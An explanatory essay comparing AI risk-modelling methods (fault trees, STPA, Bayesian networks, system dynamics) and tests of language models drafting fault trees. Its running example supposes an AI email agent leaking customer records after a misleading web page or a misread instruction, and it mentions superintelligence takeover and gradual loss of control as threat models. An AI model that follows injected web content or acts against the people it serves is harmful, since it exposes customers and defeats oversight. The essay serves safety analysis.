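The two kinds of loss of control need almost opposite responses. People may be able to do little once a superintelligence is acting against them, so Chin puts most safeguards before that point, such as halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated research. In the gradual case, the hazard is useful AI that people want, so society has to manage its adoption and make sure that people who lose their jobs can still meet their needs. Chin's diagrams show, without assigning any probabilities, that a regulator that only tested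 models before release would have little effect on the gradual path.

Trees also show where a path is hard to block. If almost anything could start a war, there is no particular event to prevent. Chin acknowledges that each diagram covers only one scenario. This makes bottlenecks hard to find, because every step on a single path looks like one. An analyst needs to draw several paths to see which steps they share.

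### Finding the costly steps

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind decide which steps of a cyberattack deserve attention by looking for "bottlenecks", stages that are especially hard for the attacker. In Barrett and Baum's tree, a bottleneck is a condition that matters simply because nothing can happen without it. But a necessary step can be very easy, and AI help with an easy step changes little.

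Suppose an attack has four stages that take a skilled person 2, 30, 5 and 3 days, or 40 days in all. An AI that did the first stage instantly would shorten the attack by only 5%, while one that cut the second stage from 30 days to 3 would shorten it by about two-thirds, to 13 days. Many people who couldn't spare 40 days might manage 13. The third stage would then be the slowest, and defenders would need to look there next.

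To apply this to real attacks, Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks to choose seven typical attack chains. They compare these chains to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. If AI makes these attacks much cheaper, attackers can carry out more of them. They then looked for the costly stages in each chain, using records of past breaches and experts' estimates of relative cost, and they propose testing whether an AI reduces the time, skill or effort those stages require.

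This is more useful to a defender than a general score for hacking ability, which doesn't show where to spend money. The team found that existing tests focused heavily on exploiting software flaws and often neglected other stages, such as researching a target or avoiding detection. It also concluded that AI mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale. That conclusion dates from March 2025 and rests partly on tests of one model, so it is weak evidence of what newer models can do.

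The method still needs rough estimates of which stages take the most resources, and Rodriguez and colleagues admit that these are subjective and depend on the context. But recognizing that one stage takes much longer than another may be easier for experts than estimating the chance that a whole attack succeeds.

### Can a map rank risks?

The main objection to maps is that they can't rank risks or show when a safeguard is good enough. The data-leak tree illustrates the first problem. An analyst without figures would probably deal with the open log file first, because it bypasses both safeguards. That was sensible when the log accounted for 45% of the risk. But the tree would look the same if the chance of an open log were one in a million per month, in which case the log would account for less than 0.2% of the risk.

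Some comparisons don't depend on likelihoods, though. The permission check guards against both misread instructions and misleading web pages, so a perfect check would be at least as good as a perfect filter for web pages whatever the probabilities, provided it costs no more.

Choosing between removing the log file and improving the permission check requires only rough likelihoods. Halving the check's failure rate lowers the chance of a leak by 0.0003 a month. Removing the log lowers it by about the chance that the log is open. The company therefore only has to judge whether the log is likely to be open more than about once in 280 years, which is equivalent to 0.0003 a month. An engineer who has found it open twice in the past five years can answer that without a study. The 0.0003 depends on other estimates, but the engineer's answer would hold even if they were badly wrong.

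Bad numbers can also do harm. GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, from the institute where Barrett and Baum worked, warns that people are tempted to produce quick estimates and can easily overlook their flaws. Better analysis takes more work, and decision-makers may not use it, so analysts need to judge when it is worth doing. For example, if a company can close a log file in five minutes, it should do so without analyzing the risk first.

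A map is less helpful for deciding how much safety is enough. Barrett and Baum's tree implies that perfect containment would prevent the catastrophe, but nobody can promise that. Whether a 10% chance of containment failing is acceptable depends on the other five conditions and on how much risk society will tolerate. Broad probability bands are enough to decide when the estimate is far from the limit, but they are too wide to help when it is close. If the limit is one in a million and the estimate is around one in a hundred, nobody needs a more exact figure to see that the safeguards are inadequate.

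Another difficulty is adding up many small risks. The summary that Wisakanto and colleagues propose reports the highest risk level of any scenario, so that averaging doesn't hide the worst one. But suppose an AI system has ten independent scenarios, each with a 0.5% chance of killing at least 700 people. Each scenario gets a risk level of 5, so the system does too. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9%, which would get a 6. A regulator checking whether the safeguards were sufficient would have to go back to the grid and count the scenarios.

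## The case for other kinds of model

With or without numbers, a tree breaks an accident into events and shows how one leads to another. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks this misses much of how complex systems go wrong. Leveson writes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that most safety tools are 50 to 70 years old, and that the assumptions about accident causes behind fault trees, bow-ties and standard PRA are no longer complete. If that is right, a tree for AI risk will leave out some accidents, and better probabilities won't fix that.

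### Accidents in which nothing fails

The Mars Polar Lander crashed even though its legs, sensors, software and engines all worked as designed. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain why in *STPA Handbook*. The lander was supposed to slow its descent with engines and shut them off as soon as it touched the ground. Sensors on the legs signalled to the software when the craft had landed, but they also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. This was expected, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements, perhaps because the software wasn't meant to be running at that point. The programmers had started it early to spread the load on the processor, so it treated the false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

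A less serious case occurred on the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. Parked cars on a ferry do exactly that, so the rental cars would not start when they reached port, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. Testing the cars and the ferries separately would not have revealed the problem.

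Leveson argues that event-based methods work only if parts behave the same way alone as they do together, and if there are no feedback loops. The methods also require failures to be random enough to have a probability, and Leveson thinks the failures of software and people are not. A program with a missing instruction, for example, fails every time that instruction is needed, rather than at some rate as a worn valve does.

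The argument about probability is the weaker one. The conditions themselves may be uncertain, and an analyst can assign them a probability, since probability in Kaplan and Garrick's sense is a degree of confidence. An analyst can also write "software mistakes leg movement for a landing" at the bottom of a fault tree, but the hard part is thinking of it. Someone who goes through the parts asking how each might break has little reason to ask what could go wrong when they all work.

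### The data leak as a control problem

Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a control problem. The analyst looks for ways the people and software controlling a system could fail to keep it within safe limits, rather than for broken parts.

The first step is to list the losses that matter to anyone with a stake in the system. For the company whose AI agent answers customers' emails, these might be the exposure of private data, money stolen from customers, and the loss of the email service.

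The next step is to define the hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions, a narrower meaning than Kaplan and Garrick's. "Someone without permission can read a customer's record" is a hazard, but "the permission check fails" is only a possible cause, because it describes one part of the system. Negating the hazard gives a safety constraint, which here is that the system must not let anyone without permission read a customer's record.

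The analyst then draws the control loops. Each controller, human or software, gives commands and uses the feedback it receives to build a model of the situation.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Set the rules for the agent | Monthly reports |
| Engineer on duty | Shuts down or restarts the agent | Alarms and the log file |
| Human reviewer | Approves or blocks an email | The text of the email |
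| Permission check | Allows or refuses an action | The action and the list of permitted actions |
| AI agent | Sends emails and looks up records | Customers' emails and web pages |

Drawing the loops changes one conclusion from the trees. The fault tree showed the log file only as a way for data to escape, and removing it cut the misuse of data by 72%. The control diagram shows that the engineer also uses the log to find out what the agent has done. If the copies of emails in the log let the company detect 90% of the agent's leaks, and it would detect only half without them, removing the log would cut misuse by just 19%, and encrypting it would be a better choice.

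Now the analyst takes each command and asks how it could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas give four ways, shown here for the engineer's command to shut the agent down:

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The agent keeps running while it sends records to strangers |
| Given | The shutdown interrupts the agent while it is withdrawing a misdirected email |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | The shutdown comes after the records have gone |
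| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The engineer restarts the agent while the misleading web page is still up |

The second row is easy to overlook because shutting the agent down sounds safe. The shutdown might well appear as a success in an event tree.

The last step is to find scenarios that explain how the unsafe commands could come about, or why a safe command might have no effect. In one scenario for the reviewer, a customer copies a friend into an email conversation and later asks for some account details. The agent replies to everyone. The permission check allows this because its rules let the agent write to anyone already taking part. The reviewer's screen shows the text and the customer's name but not the other recipients, so the reviewer approves the email and the friend receives the account details.

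As with the Mars lander, every part has worked as designed. The agent did not misread an instruction, no web page misled it, and the check applied its rules correctly. The scenario therefore doesn't appear on the fault tree, and the 0.0011 chance of a leak doesn't include it. To prevent it, the company needs only a screen that shows the recipients, not a more reliable check or a more careful reviewer. To cover deliberate attacks, the analyst also asks how someone could forge, alter or block the commands and feedback.

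Mylius applied the method to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies it to AI tools that help with safety analysis. The hazards it lists include an unlogged call to the AI model and a report emailed with known errors still in it.

### Finding hazards without ranking them

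Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with older methods, including fault trees and event trees, STPA found all the same scenarios and many more, at lower cost. Leveson (2003) reports that an early STPA analysis was more complete than a fault tree of the same system. These claims come from the method's inventor, and the additional scenarios aren't necessarily more important than those the older methods find.

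People who prefer trees reply that somebody then has to decide what to fix first. STPA is a worst-case method. Its users record an unsafe command even if a safeguard would probably catch it, and they don't debate which case is more likely. They can rank their findings by the losses each one leads to, but that ranking leaves out likelihood. For the email company, the misread instruction, the open log file and the copied-in friend would all get the same rank, because each leads to private data being exposed.

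The list can also become very long. If five controllers each have six commands, and each command can be unsafe in four ways, there are already 120 combinations, each of which can have several scenarios. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) warns that the number of items can grow exponentially. Touzet and colleagues say that scenarios without estimates cannot support real trade-offs. STPA runs into this problem sooner than a fault tree, whose gates at least show which failures are enough by themselves to cause the top event.

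This is a good reason not to rely on STPA alone, but it doesn't answer Leveson's complaint, because a scenario missing from a tree gets no rank either. The company could use STPA to find the scenario with the copied-in friend, add "the rules allow a harmful email" to its fault tree, and then ask how often customers copy other people into their emails.

### From a fault tree to a Bayesian network

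Another alternative is a Bayesian network, which keeps the probabilities but changes the diagram. It consists of variables, called nodes, joined by arrows. Each node's probabilities depend on its parents, which are the nodes that point to it. A node without parents has an ordinary probability. Every other node has a table of probabilities with one row for each combination of its parents' states.

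Any standard fault tree can be rewritten this way. Each basic event becomes a node without parents, and each gate becomes a node whose parents are its inputs. In the data-leak tree, the AND gate above "the agent sends data out" has three inputs: a harmful attempt, a failed check and a reviewer's miss. Its table has eight rows, with a probability of 1 in the row where all three happen and 0 in the other seven. In the table for the OR gate at the top, only the row where the log is closed and the agent sends nothing has a 0. The network gives the same chance of a leak as the tree, 0.0010957.

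The advantage of the network is that evidence can enter at any node, and the calculation then updates all the others. Suppose the company learns that data leaked this month, and later that the log file was closed the whole time:

| What the company knows | Chance the log was open | Chance the agent misread an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.05% | 2% |
| Data leaked | 46% | 37% |
| Data leaked and the log was closed | 0% | 67% |

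Ruling out the log makes the misread instruction much more likely, even without any new evidence about the agent. An analyst could work this out by hand from a small fault tree, but it is a routine calculation in a network.

The tables can also contain numbers between 0 and 1, so a network can represent an open log that leads to a leak nine times in ten. With a gate, an open log is either enough for a leak or not. An arrow can run from one safeguard to another if the failure of the first makes the second less reliable.

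The drawback is that the tables double in size with each yes-or-no parent, so ten parents give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows. For a gate, the logic determines every row, but no panel of experts could give 1,024 considered estimates. Modellers therefore try to keep the number of arrows small. In a network of ten yes-or-no variables with no more than two parents each, the tables have at most 40 rows altogether.

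The arrows in an ordinary Bayesian network also can't form a loop. If better attacks lead to better defences, which lead to new kinds of attack, the network can't show the whole cycle, and neither can a fault tree.

### Using a network to set a threshold

Several AI companies have promised to act when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, but they often define that level with words such as "meaningful" or "significant". *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to make such thresholds measurable. One node would stand for the risk itself, with states such as "low" or "intolerable". The nodes pointing towards it would cover what AI models can do, how attackers behave and how well defences work.

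Their case study is phishing. A very simple network for it might have two parents, with these invented probabilities:

| AI writes convincing messages | Email filters keep up | Chance that the risk is intolerable |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.1 |
| Yes | No | 0.6 |
| No | Yes | 0.01 |
| No | No | 0.1 |

If the chance of convincing messages is 0.5 and the chance that filters keep up is 0.8, the chance of intolerable risk is

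0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.114

If a test then shows that the messages are definitely convincing, the figure rises to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2. A regulator who had set the limit at 0.15 would have to act. If the filters later improved, the same calculation would give a lower figure.

Jackson and colleagues gather evidence for both sides of such a network. They cite an experiment by Heiding and colleagues in which 54% of people clicked on links in fully automated phishing messages, matching the rate for messages by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing messages. In the same research, an AI model detected 97% of phishing messages with no false alarms. A capability score would include only the click rate. Jackson and colleagues also report that observed phishing attacks rose from about 275,000 in the second quarter of 2020 to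 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025, though the counts alone don't show how much of the rise was caused by AI.

Jackson and colleagues prefer networks to fault trees partly because they see fault trees as too static for monitoring AI systems that adapt. This criticism is only partly fair, because anyone can put a new number into a fault tree, though the tree has no built-in way to work out what a new test result means for everything else. A network also goes out of date if nobody supplies it with evidence, and people need to review its arrows regularly as well as its numbers. Some of the evidence may be biased, since security companies have a commercial reason to exaggerate threats. Society still has to decide what counts as intolerable, however good the network becomes.

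### Harm that builds up slowly

Some possible catastrophes have no obvious first event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could destroy civilisation or permanently cripple it. The "decisive" kind is an abrupt event, such as the superintelligence takeover at the top of Barrett and Baum's tree. In the "accumulative" kind, smaller disruptions such as manipulation, cyberattacks and the erosion of trust make one another worse and gradually weaken institutions and markets. Eventually, a modest shock that society could once have absorbed causes a collapse it can't recover from.

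Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience and loses 3 in the first year. Weakened institutions repair less damage, so each year's loss is 20% larger than the one before. After five years the society has 78 points left, and after ten it has 22. If it needs 50 points to survive a major cyberattack, it would survive one at the end of year five but collapse after the same attack at the end of year ten. The numbers are invented, but they show why this pathway is so hard to model with an event tree. An analyst could make the cyberattack the initiating event, but the branch probabilities would then depend mostly on the ten years before the tree begins.

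A fault tree does slightly better, because a voting gate could represent a collapse that happens when any five of ten institutions have failed. That gate gives 252 minimal cut sets. But the tree would have to treat each institution as either working or failed, and it could not show two institutions weakening each other.

STPA does not require a first event, because its hazards are states that a system can drift into. In a passage quoted in *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016), Leveson describes an accident as the result of "an adaptive feedback function that fails to maintain safety" as conditions change. An analyst could ask who is supposed to notice the loss of resilience, what information reaches them and what they can do about it. For a whole society, the answer may be that nobody is in charge, which would be useful to know but wouldn't show how much time is left.

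To estimate that, modellers can use system dynamics, which follows quantities over time and lets each affect the others, as resilience affects its own decline in the example. Marais and Leveson's *Archetypes for Organisational Safety* recommends it for studying how common flaws in an organisation's safety culture lead to accidents, because most event-based techniques capture such interactions poorly. It fits Kasirzadeh's pathway better than any tree. But the result depends heavily on rates that nobody has measured. If the yearly loss in the example grew by 10% instead of 20%, the society would still have 52 points after ten years and would survive the attack.

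### How far dynamic trees help

Engineers have tried to extend the method to address these limits. Dynamic fault trees add gates that represent the order of failures. In a dynamic event tree, a computer simulates the system over time and adds a branch whenever a safeguard might act or fail, so the timing comes from the simulation rather than the analyst. There are similar efforts for bow-ties, such as *Building Nonlinear, Systemic Bow Ties, Using Functional Barriers* (2024).

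These methods help most with timing. Suppose the company's agent leaks ten records a minute. If an engineer stops it after five minutes, 50 records get out, compared with 500 if the engineer takes fifty minutes. The ordinary event tree treats both as leaks detected within an hour, while a dynamic event tree could separate them. A dynamic tree could also include an agent that slows down when the mail server is busy, or an alarm that goes off only after a certain number of emails.

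But a simulation contains only the interactions programmed into it. It would miss the friend copied into the email unless its designers had included copied recipients and the rule about them. For a gradual pathway, it would need the same unknown rates as a system dynamics model. If attackers change their methods when a safeguard improves, the modeller has to specify how, which requires a model of the attackers' decisions.

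Jackson and colleagues write in their workshop report that building time and feedback into a risk model is technically feasible, but needs many more estimates and adds to the uncertainty. A modeller can also keep a simple model and update it often, or use agent-based modelling, which simulates many individual attackers and defenders and their effects on each other. Workshop participants worried that the field has too few people and too little money to keep up with new risks.

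### Keeping several models

The workshop report compares SaferAI's approach with the Bayesian network for thresholds. SaferAI's approach follows particular attacks step by step and estimates the damage. The Bayesian network leaves out the details of individual attacks and represents the wider conditions that make the risk tolerable or not. People behind both proposals helped write the report, so the comparison is not independent, but both sides had a say in it.

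They write that there is no consensus on whether fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks or other diagrams best suit each class of AI risk, and they do not choose one themselves. Participants also doubted that more detailed models are worth building when there is so little evidence, because the detail can make the results look more accurate than they are.

There was some agreement that the field should expect to need several models. One reason is that different decisions call for different models. A regulator who wants to know whether an AI system has crossed a limit needs a model that defines the limit clearly and is cautious about the worst case. A company choosing between safeguards needs one that traces causes in detail, but rough estimates may be enough.

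Models built on different assumptions can also be used to check one another. Suppose two models estimate the yearly damage from a type of attack at $20 million and $200 million, but in both, better email filters would help more than staff training. A company can buy the filters without settling which total is right. If the models' results for the filters differ too, comparing their assumptions may show why.

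Agreement between models is reassuring only if they are independent. Two models that take their numbers from the same nine experts, or from the same AI system, could easily share a mistake. Jackson and colleagues point to weather forecasting, where forecasters combine several models and give more weight to those with a better record. Forecasters can build that record because they find out the next day whether they were right. Nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, so the weights would be a matter of judgment.

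Touzet and colleagues suggest drawing the paths to harm with fault trees or event trees, then using a method such as a Bayesian network to calculate the probabilities and the links between them. The email company could use STPA before both steps, because a tree, or a network made from it, would include the copied-in friend only if somebody had already thought of that case.

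## Are all the ways of failing on the tree?

The data-leak tree left out leaks like the one to the copied-in friend. Suppose these have a probability of 0.002 a month. The true chance of a leak is then about 0.0031 a month, not the 0.0011 calculated from the tree, and the open log file accounts for 16% of it instead of 45%. Better estimates for the existing branches would not have revealed either mistake.

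The three views of trees first differ over completeness. Someone who wants a total to compare with a legal limit needs a nearly complete tree, since every missing route makes the total too low. Someone who wants a map can tolerate some gaps, though these may lead them to put safeguards in the wrong place. Leveson objects that analysts who look for broken parts will keep missing the same kinds of accident. How much the gaps matter depends on whether people notice that a tree is incomplete, and on how complete trees have been in practice.

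### The car that won't start

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice when a fault tree is missing branches. College students saw a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Two more groups did the same with "pruned" trees that lacked three of the six branches. The researchers later repeated the test with car mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience.

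Anyone who noticed the gap should have moved the share of the missing branches to "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give these results:

| Group | People | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 93 | None | 7.8% | |
| Students | 29 | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
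| Students | 26 | Battery, fuel system, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | 13 | None | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics | 16 | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students who saw the full tree attributed a combined 39% of failures to the starting system, ignition and mischief. When those branches were removed, the share assigned to "all other problems" rose by only 6 percentage points. The rest went to the remaining branches, with the battery's share rising from 26% to 43%. The last column is based on estimates from people who saw the full tree, not breakdown records, so the experiment tests whether people's estimates are consistent rather than accurate.

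Slovic and colleagues describe the professional car mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gaps as ordinary people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", while students with the same pruned tree moved 16%. But the mechanics still put more than half of the missing share in the wrong place.

In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures less likely overall. An incomplete tree can therefore lead people to underestimate how likely an accident is, as well as to misjudge its causes.

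The way a tree divides the causes matters too. When the experimenters presented one set of problems as two branches, people thought it caused about 30% more failures than when they saw it as one. A tree for AI risk that has four branches for kinds of misuse and one for accidents may therefore make misuse look more important than it is. The amount of detail under a branch made little difference, as people who saw only its name judged its importance about as well as people who saw everything beneath it. An analyst who can't develop a branch should therefore at least name it.

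*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) tested three explanations for these results. People may not think of causes that the tree doesn't show. They may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, and put it under one that is shown. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. The experiment found that the first was a broad threat to estimates of likelihood, and that the second could add to it.

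### The reactor study and the accidents that followed

In the *Reactor Safety Study*, Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. The group reported in September 1978 that the study had made great advances, but they couldn't tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were "certain that the error bands are understated", and blamed thin data, poor statistics and inconsistent treatment of uncertainty.

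Slovic and colleagues add a psychological reason. The team had set its ranges with a procedure that, in experiments, makes people overconfident. When people give a range that they are 98% sure contains the right answer, the answer falls outside it 20% to 50% of the time, instead of the expected 2%.

A panel of the American Physical Society also objected that the study's estimates of deaths covered only the first 24 hours after an accident. Radioactive caesium could expose large populations to small doses for much longer, and any resulting cancers might not appear for years.

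In March 1979, two months after the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and the reactor began to lose cooling water. The operators misread their instruments and turned down the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

Rasmussen's team deserves credit for ranking small leaks above a burst main pipe as a source of trouble, and for insisting that analysts allow for operators' mistakes. A small leak and operators' mistakes were both central to the accident. But a fault tree can more easily include an operator who forgets to start a pump than one who turns down a working pump, believing that the reactor has too much water. Slovic and colleagues trace the operators' repeated misdiagnoses to poor training and a badly designed control room, which are not component failures.

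A tree can include a way of failing but underestimate its probability, as the 2011 Fukushima accident illustrates. An earthquake cut the Japanese plant off from the power grid, a tsunami flooded most of its backup generators, and three reactors melted down. Rasmussen's team had considered tsunamis. It wrote that coastal plants must be designed for the largest waves anyone could expect, and treated the remaining risk as negligible. The study was about American plants, so Fukushima doesn't directly refute it. But the reasoning was weak for any coastal plant, because the protection depends on someone correctly estimating the largest wave. Slovic and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people living on flood plains tended to treat the floods they had recently seen as the worst that could happen.

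### Was one in 20,000 right?

The obvious test of the estimate is to count core melts. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years in total, of which American reactors account for about 5,000. The answer depends on what one counts:

| What one counts | Expected at 1 in 20,000 | Observed | Chance of at least that many if the estimate is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| American reactors that melted | 0.25 | 1 | 22% |
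| Accidents worldwide | 1 | 3 | 8% |
| Reactors that melted worldwide | 1 | 5 | 0.4% |

The three accidents are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The counts would be higher if the table included smaller fuel melts at early reactors.

The first row gives no reason to doubt the study, but the last seems to count strongly against it. A defender can object that Chernobyl was a Soviet design unlike either of the two American plants the study analysed, and that the last row counts the three Fukushima melts as independent although one wave caused them all. A critic can reply that the study was supposed to cover rare events that affect several safeguards at once. The critic can add that American plants became safer after Three Mile Island, so their later record makes the 1975 estimate look more accurate than it was.

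Near-accidents are more common than core melts, so they should give a clearer answer. In 1982 the consultants Science Applications Inc. used them to estimate the risk and concluded that the study's figures were too low. The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations replied that the consultants' figures were too high by a factor of 30. Rasmussen later pointed out that the study's estimate for melts was close to that of NUREG-1150, the Commission's newer analysis of five plants, but both estimates came from models that could have left out the same things.

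After half a century, the record supports using the study to identify ways a reactor can fail more than it supports relying on its totals. The study drew attention to small leaks and the role of operators years before most engineers took them seriously enough, but nobody can show that its core-melt figure was right to within a factor of several. In 1976, the physicist John Holdren argued that very small figures are doubtful because a serious error in the analysis is much more likely than the accident whose probability it calculates. If a tree gives a probability of one in ten million, even a small chance that the analyst forgot something can add more to the risk than everything on the tree.

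### Totals as lower bounds

Rasmussen's team knew that a reactor had to keep its core cool and its radioactivity inside, so an analyst could take each function in turn and ask how it might fail. A general-purpose AI model has no fixed list of functions. The same model may write software, draft contracts and answer questions about medicines, and people keep finding new uses for it. Some of its failures are also hard to recognise, because a wrong answer can look like a right one.

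Anyone who models AI risk therefore has to choose a few scenarios and leave out the rest. SaferAI chose nine from about 560 combinations for cybercrime, even though analysts in that field share a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, MITRE ATT&CK. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control, and no objective test of whether a set of scenarios is large enough. They conclude from their 2026 workshop that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on the risk.

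A regulator can use a lower bound to fail an AI system but not to pass it. Suppose the limit is a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe per year. If the chosen scenarios add up to one in 400, the system is over the limit whatever the missing scenarios would add. If they add up to one in 5,000, the system could still reach the limit, because the missing scenarios would need to carry only four times as much risk as the chosen ones. Nobody can rule that out by studying the chosen scenarios more carefully.

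The total is a lower bound only if the estimates for the chosen scenarios are not too high. Leaving out a route to harm lowers the total, but leaving out a safeguard or a necessary condition raises it, because an AND gate then multiplies one probability too few. SaferAI's models contain both kinds of omission, since they cover only part of cybercrime and assume that a developer's safeguards don't hinder attackers.

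Jackson and colleagues think lower bounds are still useful for finding the dominant paths and comparing safeguards. Lower bounds can help compare safeguards, because a better reviewer will stop more of the agent's misread instructions however many other routes exist. They are less reliable for finding the dominant path, which may be missing from the tree, as it was when the log file seemed dominant until somebody added the copied-in friend.

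### Checklists, incident records and an "other" branch

One remedy is a checklist that makes analysts look for harm where they have not already imagined a scenario. The method of Wisakanto and colleagues starts with four groups of features of an AI system: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what its tools and surroundings let it do, and the parts of society it could affect. The analyst considers each feature alone and in combination with others, and asks how the system could cause harm both by being good at something and by being bad at it.

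The email company's list of things the agent's tools let it do would include "can reply to everyone in a conversation", which might well have led someone to think of the copied-in friend. Asking about competence points to a different failure, since an agent that is very good at finding records might find one that the customer had no right to see.

The car experiment suggests such a list can be short, since naming a branch worked nearly as well as developing it. But it also suggests that people will trust the list too much. The list's headings cover only dangers somebody has already imagined, and a missing heading is as easy to overlook as a missing branch.

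Records of real incidents can include things nobody imagined, but they are a poor sample. According to Jackson and colleagues, workshop participants worried that developers publicise successes rather than failures, that reports often lack detail about what the AI did, and that sources differ widely about the damage. Public trackers of software flaws typically don't record whether AI played a part in an attack. Siddique (2026) points out in *The Competence Shadow* that companies also keep many of their incident records private for fear of lawsuits.

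A database compiled from news reports would have a further bias. Slovic and colleagues describe a count of stories in two American newspapers, which printed about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. An analyst who relied on news reports of AI incidents could easily give strange or frightening failures too much room on the tree.

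Incident records may be more useful for testing old trees than for drawing new ones. Each time something goes wrong, the company can check whether the route was already on its tree. If three of its last ten leaks took routes that were not, the listed routes account for about 70% of leaks, and a better estimate of the total is

0.0011 / 0.7 ≈ 0.0016

The difference of about 0.0005 belongs on a branch labelled "other". The students and mechanics also had such a branch but assigned it far too little probability, so counting accidents is a better way to estimate it than asking people how complete the tree feels. Counting works only for accidents that happen often enough. For a catastrophe that has never happened, an analyst can still calculate how large the "other" branch would have to be to change the decision. In the regulator's case, it would have to be four times the listed total.

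Although an "other" branch doesn't show which safeguard to choose, it is a good reason to include some that work however a failure happens. If the company limited its agent to sending out a few records an hour, that would reduce the damage from misread instructions, misleading web pages, copied-in friends and any failures nobody has thought of.

### Trees drafted by AI

Language models are trained on accounts of more accidents than any analyst has read about, and they are cheap to run, so they might be able to find failures that analysts leave off the tree. Early attempts were discouraging. In *Impact of Generative AI (Large Language Models) on the PRA model construction*, Rychkov, Picoco and Caleca (2024) asked Microsoft's Copilot for the fault tree of a system that works if any two of its three components work. Such a system fails if A and B fail, if A and C fail, or if B and C fail. Copilot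 left out the third pair and found no error when the researchers asked it to check the tree. It identified the missing pair only after they added the word "any" to the description. Newer models soon got all the examples right at the first attempt.

By July 2026 the results on nuclear systems were much better. In *Fault Tree Automation Through a Constraint-Driven Large Language Model*, Kim and Kim gave a customised GPT explicit rules and engineering knowledge. It produced complete fault trees from plant diagrams with expert-level accuracy, judged by their minimal cut sets and top-event probabilities.

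Other tests show that a draft can look right and still contain many errors. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models a diagram of pipes and instruments and had them carry out a hazard and operability study, which examines what would happen if a flow, pressure or temperature departed from its normal value. All four models' worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios made sense. The models included GPT-4o, which is far behind the best of late 2026, so the percentages are out of date. Even so, someone who reviews a draft quickly could still miss errors because it resembles an expert's work.

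Much also depends on whether the model has to find the failures or only arrange them. In *ACE*, Venkatesh, Oudmans and Zurfluh had small open models turn engineering documents into bow-tie diagrams. When the document was a table that already listed each failure with its cause and effect, the models often scored above 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match with an expert's diagram. When similar information was in ordinary prose, they invented some events and gave others the wrong role. Larger models would presumably do better, but even a perfect score would show only that they could diagram failures the document's writers already knew about.

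Tests that reward a model for finding something new are hard to design. *Structured Reasoning for Fault Tree Generation through Schema-Guided Decomposition* (Kim, Souza and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing the minimal cut sets of an AI's tree with those of an expert's, which avoids penalising a tree that has the same logic but a different shape. Suppose an AI drafted the data-leak tree, found the log file and the misread instruction, missed the web page and added the copied-in friend. The draft would match two of the expert's three cut sets. The friend would count as an error because it is not in the expert's tree, though it is the most useful thing in the draft.

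Asking people to rate the scenarios avoids this problem. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) used a language model to write 8,356 scenarios of what could go wrong when AI agents do office work. Workers who knew the jobs rated 450 of the scenarios, giving them an average of 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility and 3.70 for usefulness. These are good ratings, and the method produced far more scenarios than a workshop could, but the ratings don't show what is missing from the full set.

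A draft may also affect what the human analyst finds. Siddique argues that an engineer who starts from an AI's analysis will think within its categories, spend most of the time checking what is there, and doubt any hazard the AI didn't list. Managers who see how quickly the AI works may also allow less time for the review. To illustrate this, Siddique supposes that an engineer working alone would find 85% of the hazards and the AI 65%. With the other figures Siddique chooses, an engineer who starts from the AI's draft finds only about 9% of what it missed, so together they find

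0.65 + 0.35 × 0.09 ≈ 0.68

which is worse than the engineer alone. If the engineer finishes an analysis first and the AI then suggests additions, they find 90%.

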